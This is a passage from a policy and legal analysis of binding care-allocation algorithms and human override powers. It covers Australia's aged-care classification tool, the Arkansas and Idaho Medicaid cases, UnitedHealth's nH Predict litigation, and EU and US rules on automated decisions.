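Formally, a person still makes each decision. The assessment delegate has legal authority to approve an application after the assessor has finished. Delegates approve access to funded services under section 65 of the Act and decide the classification level under section 78. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care assessor portal user guide 10 assessment delegate processes* (2026) describes how the delegate opens a queue of assessments awaiting a decision, with a dashboard showing how many are pending, how many are assigned to her and how many are unassigned.

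Delegates must make classification decisions according to criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules. The department reads section 81-10 as preventing them from approving any ongoing level other than the one the IAT produces. A fact can therefore lead a delegate to a different level only if it changes an answer on the form. Delegates are in much the same position as the Dutch student-grant officials who were formally responsible for each decision but pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal.

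Delegates and assessors can still recommend or approve the short-term pathways and residential care. According to Social Mag, the professional also helps to prepare the support plan and approve some services within the limits of the computer's result. An assessor can therefore influence how someone uses level 3 funding, but cannot decide whether level 3 is enough.

The department has also argued that assessors' answers are to blame when the tool gives a wrong result, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the department had "missed the point". Wrong answers can produce a wrong level, but so can accurate ones if the form leaves out a decisive fact or the formula gives a problem too little weight. An assessor can then prevent the wrong level only by entering an answer she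 knows to be wrong, as in the input adjustment described earlier.

If the department relies on assessors to get the inputs right, it needs to know that they are competent. *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, a UA.News article relaying a report in The Guardian, reports that the Ombudsman found the department had not verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, or made sure that assessment organisations met the quality-control terms of their contracts. The department had planned to monitor overrides from the first day.

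### The case for equal treatment

The department's main argument for a binding result is that people with similar characteristics and needs should get the same funding. It has also argued that approvals under the old arrangements varied between regions and that people left funds unspent. Aged-care funding is limited, so money that one person doesn't need could help someone else.

These concerns are reasonable, since most people would call it unfair if two people in the same condition got different packages because of where they lived. But uneven approvals alone don't show that assessors were inconsistent, because some regions may have had frailer applicants. The department would have to measure applicants' needs independently to separate the two explanations. Regional variation could also persist under a binding formula, because assessors in one region may code the same difficulty more severely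 than assessors in another.

Unspent money is also ambiguous, because a person may have more funding than she needs or may be unable to find a cleaner or a nurse. The new programme has raised the same question. Head Topics reports that the MP Rebekha Sharkie claimed in Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, although the sector could have served 30,000 more people. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers' limited capacity. If he is right, limited capacity may also explain some of the money that older people left in their packages.

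Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* reports that Rae also argued the old system misallocated A$4 billion. The article accepts that this may be true, but replies that correcting errors doesn't by itself create a system older people can understand and challenge. The figure also depends on what counts as a correct allocation. If officials compared the old awards with the new algorithm's results, they assumed the algorithm was right.

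The same problem affects the media reports, cited in the article, of people whose funding fell after a reassessment even though their needs had increased. The department could see such a case as correcting an earlier award that was too generous, and the family could see it as an error by the algorithm. To settle the question, someone would have to assess the person's needs without relying on either system, because comparing the two awards can't prove either view.

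The equal-treatment argument is strongest for the priority category. If a fixed number of packages is released each month, moving one applicant forward makes others wait longer, and an assessor sees only the applicant she is assessing. The argument is weaker for applicants whose need the form doesn't capture. The tool will treat everyone with the same unrecorded need alike, but it will assign them all to the wrong level.

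### What the reviews can show

An applicant who disagrees with a level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department in writing for a review. In its papers, the department presents this review as the remedy when a client, an assessor or a delegate disagrees with the algorithm, but only the client or a registered supporter can request it. An assessor may be the first to notice a mistake but must rely on one of them to act.

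According to Open Forum, about 800 people had formally requested reviews by late March 2026, almost five months after the launch. Neither that number nor the share of reviews that succeed can show how often the algorithm is wrong, because applicants decide for themselves whether to request a review. Suppose the department makes 100,000 decisions, of which 2,000 are wrong. If 250 people with wrong decisions and 750 people with correct ones request reviews, accurate reviews will change a quarter of those 1,000 decisions. The share will be the same if 20,000 decisions are wrong and the same number of people from each group request reviews.

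People who live alone, are confused or are very ill are probably less likely to write to the department within 28 days. The review figures could therefore miss many of the worst errors. They could also overstate the problem, since people who think they have a strong case have the most reason to ask for a review.

If the reviewer has to apply section 81-10 as the delegate does, she can correct a wrong answer or send the person for a new assessment, but she can't choose a higher level to account for something the form missed. The number of decisions changed on review would then mostly measure mistakes in assessments. An algorithm that undervalued a common condition could leave thousands of people on too low a level without increasing that number.

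### The Ombudsman and the lessons of Robodebt

The Ombudsman's investigation became public in April 2026. Two commissioners called for human oversight, transparency and an accessible review process in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry into complaints alone could miss the algorithm itself.

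The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a 104-page report with ten recommendations on 26 October 2026, finding that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he also concluded that officials had misunderstood important parts of the law they had drawn up, and perhaps still did. The emails from October 2025 fit that criticism, since officials were still deciding how to explain the override two weeks before the law took effect.

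EconoTimes points out that the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. Nor did it establish how often they were wrong. So MND Australia's concern was partly justified. Anderson did examine the law, the system's design and the department's supervision of it. Social Mag reports that he thought the weaknesses he found justified an independent clinical evaluation. But the investigation could not establish that the algorithm underestimates people's needs, although some critics cite the report as proof that it does.

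Some of the department's evidence also came from earlier versions of the tool. In its response, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The 2024–25 assessments partly meet Taylor Fry's recommendation for a period of trial use. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations involved those earlier versions and earlier legislation. According to UA.News, he concluded that government statements gave the impression that this work concerned the current model, and that there had been no meaningful consultation on that model.

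The change in legislation matters because a tool can work well as advice but badly as a binding rule. In the earlier assessments, a person might have caught a strange result before it affected anyone. If assessors could still override the tool in 2024–25, the department may have records of how often they did so, in which direction and why. Comparing a sample of those cases with independent assessments would show whether the overrides were good. It would also provide the first data from Australian home care for applying the break-even rule.

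The report also assessed the department against the recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, which investigated an automated government scheme that wrongly calculated debts for people who had received welfare payments. Anderson found that the department had not followed two recommendations on automated decisions. One was that people should be able to seek a review and get an explanation in plain language, and that agencies should let independent experts examine their algorithms and the rules built into them. The other was that a public body should keep watch over automated decisions and audit them.

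Officials had discussed the requirement for expert examination before the launch. In October 2025 one wrote that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later Anderson said that without more transparency the IAT was a "technological black box". The official was referring to the type of model, and Anderson to the public's lack of access to it. A regression equation is easier to inspect than a large neural network, but only for people who have it. The official's colleagues had the equations and the public did not, so an applicant was no better able to check her result than if a complicated model had produced it.

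The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, almost a year after the launch and three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. Anderson welcomed this but thought it was not yet clear whether outside experts could reproduce people's results from it. The department could easily test this by giving a statistician the coded answers from a few hundred anonymised assessments, without the levels, and comparing her calculations with the official results. Any mismatch would mean that something was missing from the published rules. If the results matched, she could move on to the more useful question of which conditions the formula weights too heavily or too lightly.

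### Corrections, escalation and a change in the law

The simplest way to change a result is to correct an assessor's error in the assessment. The delegate can use an editing function in the portal to request a change within 42 days of the original decision, but this does not help when every answer is accurate. Someone whose condition has worsened needs a new assessment, which can be slow. The Australian National Audit Office found that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days outside hospitals.

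Political pressure for a proper override grew in mid-2026. HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, wrote that a June rule change had helped people in "genuinely absurd situations" but had not fixed the central problem. The government maintained at the time that the system was fundamentally sound and needed only refinement. By early July, the Senate had passed a bill from the opposition's aged-care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, to allow a human override, although the governing Labor Party voted against it. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that the minister, Rae, then promised to develop his own form of human oversight for contested decisions.

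Reactions were mixed at best. A critic quoted in the headline of SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) saw the concession as proof that the system had failed, and the opposition argued that only legislation could guarantee human review. The bill also had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and had not changed the law by late November.

Under the procedure the government announced in July, assessors can refer to the department any decision they think is wrong. In one respect this is better than an appeal, because a confused man who lives alone doesn't have to write the appeal himself. But the person who decides has not met him, and Anderson doubted that the procedure was enough. On 16 October the government announced closer review of certain decisions, and it expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027.

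This route's usefulness will depend on its speed and on what the department treats as exceptional. In Philadelphia, patients waited up to three days for treatment even though an exception needed only a phone call to the hospital pharmacy. A referral to a national department is likely to take longer, a serious drawback for someone whose disease progresses quickly. A narrow route also suits rare circumstances better than common ones, because if the form misjudges a large share of applicants, a small review team will either be overloaded or turn away people with good reasons.

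Anderson recommended a broader power that would let delegates substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process for complex cases.

Of the two grounds he proposed, "clinically inappropriate" would require a delegate to compare the result with a professional standard, although clinicians may disagree about it. "Best interests" is much looser, because almost anyone would be better off with more funding. Delegates who applied it generously could raise awards until the budget ran out, at the expense of people still waiting. Parliament could reduce this risk by requiring delegates to name the fact the form missed and explain why it justifies a different level. The department could then count these facts and add the common ones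 to the form. Its present monitoring of overrides does not help it do this.

Who gets the power also matters. A delegate usually works from the file, while an assessor has met the applicant and heard from the family. Delegates may find it easier to refuse a sympathetic case, but they will miss things that never reached the file. If Parliament gives the power to delegates, assessors will need a way to make sure that delegates receive and read their free-text notes.

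The Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025) inquiry began three days after the program's launch and produced an interim report on 26 November 2026. One of its 19 recommendations was to change the law immediately to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, so that staff could fix a wrong result before the applicant received it, rather than leaving it to a later review by the department. Head Topics reports that senators believe the algorithms often underestimate need. It also reports that more than 6,400 people died while waiting for their funding. Many people on the waiting list are very old or ill, so the figure doesn't measure how many deaths a different funding level or an earlier start would have prevented.

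Officials are also reviewing whether the priority mechanism protects vulnerable people well enough, according to Head Topics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*. The government has announced an independent review of both the classification and priority mechanisms, and expects to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

This review could supply the evidence on clinical accuracy that the Ombudsman did not collect, but it would have to look beyond people who complained. It could draw a random sample of applicants and have two experienced clinicians assess each one separately, without seeing the tool's result. If the clinicians agreed with each other but not with the tool, the tool would probably be at fault. If they disagreed with each other as often as with the tool, letting either of them override it might replace one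 doubtful level with another.

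## Court records and investigations in the United States: home-care hours and insurer predictions

In 2016, Arkansas took away its nurses' power to set home-care hours, almost ten years before Australia did the same to its assessors. The people affected were on Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes, which the states run under federal supervision. Some of them sued, as did people in Idaho, and the court records show much about how the two states' tools worked.

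### Arkansas: from 30 questions to 23 groups

*ARChoices*, a guide by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyer took the state to court, describes how nurses lost the power to decide home-care hours. Until 2013 a nurse from the Arkansas Department of Human Services visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of help to give. One programme allowed up to 56 hours a week, and another had an official maximum of 52 but allowed only 48 in practice. In 2013 the department introduced ArPath, an assessment with more than 280 questions, but the nurse still chose the hours. From 2016 the nurse asked the questions, and a set of algorithms called Resource Utilization Groups placed the person in one of 23 groups and determined the hours.

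Arkansas made the change partly to meet a federal condition. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the federal Medicaid agency approved a merger of two older programmes on the understanding that the state would start using an objective tool to allocate home-care hours.

For about three years, Arkansas nurses recorded answers to 280 questions and also decided the hours of care themselves. A researcher with those files could run the grouping algorithm on the old answers and see where its awards differed from the nurses', for example where it gave people with a particular condition far fewer hours.

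Seven people sued in January 2017. They said the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to the summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A cut of that size would leave someone on the old maximum of 56 hours with about 32. The average covers only the people who sued, though, and people whose hours had risen had no reason to join them.

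The trial court granted a temporary restraining order, which stops a defendant from acting while a case continues, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld it in November 2017. To get such an order, plaintiffs need only show that they will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm a court can't repair later. The lawsuit also challenged how the department had adopted the algorithm, so the decision did not establish that the nurses' awards were better or that the algorithm's were too low.

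The next ruling was also about procedure. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that in May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm because it had not given the public adequate notice. The department could still adopt the rule again if it followed the proper procedure. It proposed an emergency rule, which a legislative council approved the same week. The dispute then led to a contempt order against the department, which the state supreme court overturned in April 2019. In a dissent quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote that the department appeared to have circumvented Griffen's order by "running to the legislature".

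A court victory would not necessarily have restored nurses' discretion over care hours. During the dispute, a federal Medicaid official told the state that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports. The official added that the agency would not approve a subjective method such as professional discretion.

The litigation also revealed coding errors, including mistakes in how the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes. A nurse who knew a client with cerebral palsy might have noticed that his new hours looked too low, but by then she could not raise them. Public notice alone would not have fixed the coding errors either, because an agency can announce a rule correctly and still program it wrongly.

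### Idaho: budgets without reasons

Idaho used a tool to set an annual budget for each adult with developmental disabilities who received care at home or in the community. Assessors working for a contractor supplied the inputs, and the health department's software calculated the budget, according to *K W et al v. Armstrong et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho). The services in a person's plan could not cost more than the budget unless the person appealed. An assessor who thought the budget was too small could not change it.

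The tool added a constant to a weighted sum of variables. In July 2011 the department changed the weights, the variables and the constant. According to a summary of the decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2015), many people then received lower budgets, and their notices gave only the new amount.

An invented formula shows why this left people with so little to argue about. Suppose a man scores 5 for help with personal care and 2 for behaviour. Under the old rule his budget is

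$10,000 + (5 × $4,000) + (2 × $6,000) = $42,000,

and under the new one it is

$8,000 + (5 × $3,000) + (2 × $6,000) = $35,000.

He has lost $7,000 although his answers are the same. If his notice shows only "$35,000", he can't tell whether the assessor scored him differently, the department changed the formula or somebody made a typing mistake, so he doesn't know whether to challenge the assessment or the rule. Some real cuts were much larger. Courthouse News reported that one budget fell from $54,965 to $24,476.

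The department fitted its formula to records of earlier participants after discarding many incomplete or faulty records. Discarding records can distort a formula as well as make it less precise. For example, if the people with the most complicated care also had the most incomplete files, the department would have fitted the formula mainly to simpler cases, and the formula might set budgets too low for complicated ones.

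Judge B. Lynn Winmill held in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016) that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" (quoted in ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*). The U.S. Constitution requires due process, meaning a fair procedure, before a government takes away property, and these benefits counted as property. Winmill ordered the department to develop further safeguards. His ruling therefore went further than the Arkansas rulings, which concerned how the state adopted its rule.

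A separate *Declaratory Judgment* (2019) dealt with people's access to the material behind their budgets. It covered past, present and future versions of the tool, the software and data, and the training manuals and instructions for assessors. The manuals may show how the state told assessors to code a doubtful answer. But the judgment left open whether people could see the software that scored one of the tests, the Scales of Independent Behavior. Someone might therefore be able to check how the state used their test score but not how the software calculated it.

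The state has struggled to replace the tool since the parties settled in 2016, when it agreed to build a new system. According to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Idaho has yet to put a fair one in place, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master, an official who helps carry out its orders, to speed up the work. The ACLU represents the plaintiffs, so "fair" is its own judgement, but the work has clearly been delayed.

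Missouri changed its eligibility scoring in October 2024. A state that makes such a change can measure the effect without waiting for a lawsuit, by scoring the same recorded answers under the old and new rules and counting who gains and who loses eligibility. Using the same answers would separate the effect of the new rule from any change in how assessors code answers once they know about it. Outside experts could then examine the people who lose eligibility.

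### An insurer's prediction

The Arkansas and Idaho tools were openly binding, but nH Predict is supposed to be advisory. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, acquired naviHealth in 2020.

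Many older patients go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or rehabilitation before going home. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay there, how far they will recover and how much support they will need afterwards. The families suing UnitedHealth say the tool bases these estimates on a comparison with a database of six million patients, according to Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*.

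According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, works with the patient and the facility and may approve more care but may not refuse it. If the coordinator can't establish that the patient still qualifies, she refers the case to a medical director, a doctor who applies Medicare's criteria to that patient and may refuse further care. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

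The company says its medical directors don't rely on nH Predict when they refuse care. Coordinators use it to prepare for discharge, for instance by arranging help at home, and to help choose the date of a patient's next case review. The company stresses that coordinators set this date using their own clinical judgement.

Even so, the review date can affect how much care a patient gets. Suppose a woman stops meeting Medicare's criteria on the tenth day of her stay. If her coordinator reviews the case on day 12, payment may end soon afterwards, but if the review happens on day 20, she will probably get another week. Reviewing on day 12 may well be right under the rules, but the prediction would still have shortened her stay, even if the doctor who refused further payment never saw it.

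### The one per cent target

In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth had pressed employees to use the technology to cut costs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, a post critical of the insurers in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports from internal documents that naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed this target risked discipline.

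One per cent of a 20-day stay is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a single extra day would exceed it. It may instead have applied to a coordinator's patients as a group. A coordinator with 50 patients, each projected to stay 20 days, could then exceed the 1,000-day total by only 10 days.

Suppose five of those patients each need six more days than the tool projected, 30 in total. The coordinator could support six extra days for one patient, four for another and none for the other three. Or she could support all 30 days and recover 20 by getting other patients out early. A group target can therefore shorten the stays of patients whose original predictions were right.

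A target set for a coordinator can increase refusals even though she cannot refuse care herself, because she can approve fewer cases and refer more to a medical director. Suppose she has 100 borderline patients, approves 80 and refers 20 to the director, who refuses 10 of them. Under pressure to shorten stays, she approves only 40 and refers 60. The additional cases are stronger, so the director refuses a third of the 60 rather than half, but that still makes 20 refusals. The number has doubled even though he has applied the same criteria throughout and has never looked at a prediction.

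The target could therefore have doubled the number of refusals even if UnitedHealth's account of its doctors is entirely true. That possibility makes the coordinators' targets relevant to the lawsuit, although the company argues that they are irrelevant because only medical directors refuse care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) described documents about the coordinators as "directly relevant" and required the company to hand over their performance measures and disciplinary records back to November 2017.

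### What the families allege and what the court has decided

The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the families' account, reported by Medscape, UnitedHealthcare decided he could go home after about two and a half weeks of rehabilitation, although a physical therapist's notes described paralysed and weak muscles. He stayed in the facility until he died about a year later, and paid around $150,000.

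The original complaint accused the company of deliberately limiting "employees' discretion to deviate" from the predictions, according to WSFL-TV's *UnitedHealth sued for allegedly using AI to deny elderly patients care*. *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) repeats the charge that the company disciplines or dismisses staff who depart from the predictions. Medscape also reports an allegation that staff are not allowed to share the tool's reports with patients or doctors who ask for more care. If so, a patient could not find out that a prediction existed, let alone dispute it.

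| Claim | Company's answer | Court's position in its March 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict took the place of doctors in refusing care | Denies it; only medical directors refuse care, case by case | Left for later in the case |
| Coordinators had targets tied to length of stay | Their performance measures are irrelevant, since they can't refuse care | Relevant; the company must produce the documents |
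| The company punished staff for departing from the prediction | Disciplinary records are private, and the link to the claims is too speculative | Relevant for coordinators and medical directors; no finding that it happened |

The company also offered documents to show that it did not pay medical directors according to how many requests they approved or refused. These documents do not address how it judged the coordinators.

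### Refusal rates and the "90 per cent error rate"

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, used more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It found that the share of requests for care after a hospital stay that UnitedHealthcare refused rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The insurer's refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019, the year naviHealth began managing this care.

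The timing is suspicious, but UnitedHealthcare was also introducing other automation. In 2021, for example, it tested a request-handling model that made reviews faster and raised the refusal rate. According to the minutes of an internal meeting, the extra refusals were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the software was correcting mistakes, but the company would have needed an independent review of the cases to confirm this.

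These rates also cover prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to pay before care begins. Most of the families in the lawsuit complain instead that payment ended during a stay. The two issues overlap in the use of nH Predict. A presentation from January 2022 showed a coordinator running it to find the best placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation in May 2023.

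The subcommittee described the figures as troubling whether they resulted from software or human discretion. It warned that reviewers may feel pressure to approve an algorithm's recommendation without examining it, but did not find that this pressure explained the refusals.

Figures from Humana, another large insurer, support that caution because they suggest that insurers can refuse a great deal of care without nH Predict. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Humana in 2026 about new reports from the health department's inspector general. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, says Humana refused 72 per cent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, compared with an average of 41 per cent at 16 smaller insurers. naviHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict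 for those hospitals. For skilled nursing facilities, Humana's refusal rate rose from 6.3 per cent in 2022 to 13.5 per cent by June 2024, although Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017.

Press reports often repeat the families' claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. That figure is the share of appealed refusals that ended in the patient's favour, and the complaint also says that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals, with 18 refusals found wrong and two found right. The other 9,980 would not be reviewed, so the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent.

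As with reviews in Australia, the people who appeal may not be typical of everyone refused, so their success rate is a poor guide to the other refusals. HEALTH CARE un-covered, citing the inspector general's work, reports that about 95 per cent of appeals over skilled nursing care succeeded, and 97 per cent where naviHealth had handled the request. The small difference gives little reason to think naviHealth's refusals were much worse than other companies'. The high success rate overall is more worrying, because it suggests insurers were refusing many requests they could not defend.

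### A rule and a target compared

The Arkansas nurses had no power to change a patient's home-care hours. If the allegations about naviHealth are true, its coordinators faced a different constraint. They could approve more care whenever they thought a patient qualified, but doing so might count against them at their next performance review.

| | Rule that bars overriding | Target that makes it costly |
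|---|---|---|
| Who can correct a wrong result | Somebody else, on appeal or by exception | The assessor, at some risk to herself |
| Which cases get corrected | Those where someone complains | Those the assessor thinks worth the risk |
| What the file shows | The tool's result | A decision in the assessor's name |
| How outsiders learn of the constraint | They read the regulation | They need internal documents or testimony |

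One advantage of a target is that a coordinator can still act in a broken-leg case. If a patient falls and breaks a hip the day before his projected discharge, she can extend his stay without a committee's permission. Mild pressure to follow the tool might even improve her overrides. In terms of the break-even rule, if she drops her weakest overrides first, she will spoil fewer right results and still correct most of the tool's errors.

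But a target based on closeness to the prediction penalises a good override as much as a bad one. It also assumes that the prediction is right on average. In the example of 50 patients, the tool's predictions were 30 days short, so no coordinator could both meet the target and give every patient the right stay. A company that wanted careful overrides could have independent clinicians review a sample of them, and judge staff by how many were sound.

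Targets also make the tool look more accurate than it is. If coordinators keep stays within 1 per cent of the projections, patients will leave almost exactly when the software predicted, and a manager could take this as proof of accuracy. If naviHealth then adds those patients to its database, later predictions will partly reflect the company's earlier targets. Arkansas didn't have this problem to the same extent, because nobody would mistake a nurse's compliance with a compulsory rule for agreement.

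The two arrangements also divide blame differently. When an Arkansas client lost hours, the state had to defend its rule. An insurer with a target can point to the coordinator's freedom to use her judgement and to the doctor who signed the refusal. Federal policy may encourage this difference. The Medicaid agency told Arkansas not to use professional discretion, while federal rules forbid Medicare Advantage insurers to substitute software for an assessment of the individual patient. An insurer that wants its staff to follow a prediction therefore has a reason to use performance reviews rather than a written rule.

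### What can come out in court

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed only two of the families' claims to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. Federal Medicare law barred the others. The main remaining question is whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

The accuracy of nH Predict hardly matters to that question, because the company broke its promise if it let even an excellent prediction decide. It may have kept the promise if its doctors made the decisions unaided, even if those decisions were terrible. The families also want damages partly for having overpaid for their insurance, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). They could win damages for overpayment without a court deciding whether any particular patient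 needed more care.

The case was still some way from trial in late 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 14 September to submit expert evidence on whether they may represent everyone in the same position. In August the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which can protect prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The court's earlier *Scheduling Order* (2025) had the parties exchange and question trial experts between December 2026 and April 2027.

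Discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, may still reveal a great deal. The March 2026 order covers documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how much UnitedHealth expected to save on this kind of care by buying naviHealth. It also covers policies and training from 2017 onwards, so the families can compare what the company told staff before and after it adopted the tool. An outside researcher would have had almost no chance of getting these documents.

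The court did not order the company to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, because they were not relevant to a contract claim. Idaho's plaintiffs had more success in getting this kind of information. They were challenging a government's calculation of their own benefits, which gave them a much stronger claim to see how it worked.

The personnel files may also be of limited use. UnitedHealth says that they don't include managers' notes and may not give the reasons for a dismissal or mention informal reprimands. A lack of disciplinary records would therefore not prove that coordinators felt free to depart from the prediction. Allegheny's screeners felt pressure to agree with a score even though nobody had told them of a limit on overrides. Testimony from coordinators could supply some of the missing evidence, but the former employees who volunteer to speak may be those with the strongest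 complaints.

A lawsuit could in principle produce an error rate if independent clinicians read a random sample of case files and estimated what share of the refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth offered the families records for such a sample, drawn from the people they hope to represent, and said the families never replied. But the proposed class contains only people who lost benefits, so the sample would leave out everyone whose stay a coordinator extended. Clinicians could not use it to estimate how often coordinators were right to depart from the prediction, or how often they kept someone in a facility who was ready to go home.

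## Rules that require human oversight, and what a usable override needs

UnitedHealth's defence in the nH Predict case is that a doctor makes every refusal. Many laws on automated decisions also let a computer contribute to a decision about someone's care or benefits as long as a person makes the decision. These laws differ in how much that person has to do.

### When a score counts as the decision

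The most widely copied rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. One exception covers decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. This exception matters to benefit agencies because they usually act under such a law.

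An obvious way round Article 22 is to have an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment after a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks then decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains the court's reasoning that companies could get round Article 22 and leave applicants unprotected if only the bank's final step counted as the decision. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* says the judgment also treats Article 22 as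 a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it.

A care official who must approve the tool's level has even less freedom than the banks in the SCHUFA case had. But SCHUFA's score was a probability that one company calculated for another, while a care tool may add up points inside a single agency. The agency could also argue that a human assessor chose the answers. That argument seems weak if her judgement has no effect once she has entered them, but the case did not settle it.

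In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that member states had dropped the change from a draft compromise. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed their position on 21 October 2026. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, so Article 22 still applied in its original form.

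### The AI Act's overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems to design them so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, such as health care, and sorting emergency calls and patients by urgency.

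A public authority would struggle to comply if it used such a system to set care levels and let no one override the result. But the Act may not cover the simplest tools, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Washington's CARE would probably fall outside the definition even though its results are binding. Article 22 does not have this gap, because it covers automated processing of any kind.

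Overseers also have to consider fundamental rights, as well as catch inaccurate results. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 covers these rights, and gives the example of software that ranks job candidates. The supplier may have tested it against a statistical measure of fairness, but the overseer has to apply discrimination law, which depends much more on context. So she might have to reject a result that passed all the supplier's tests.

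European care agencies don't have to meet these requirements yet. High-risk systems that are not part of another product have until 2 December 2027, according to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026), and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The law that postponed the deadlines took effect on 27 July 2026, as Digital Policy Alert records.

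### American rules on refusing care

American rules for health insurers focus on what a decision is based on. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to judge whether care is necessary from the individual patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. They may use software to predict how long someone will need care, but they can't end care based on the prediction alone. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, similarly bars insurers' software from relying solely on data about groups of patients, and it allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

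Neither rule deals directly with pressure on staff earlier in the process, such as the length-of-stay targets alleged in the UnitedHealth case.

CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, is also testing a scheme that combines human review with a financial reason to refuse. WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) covers selected services in six states from January 2026 to the end of 2031, according to the agency's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. CMS hires companies to check requests for these services with the help of "enhanced technologies", according to a CMS notice quoted in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026).

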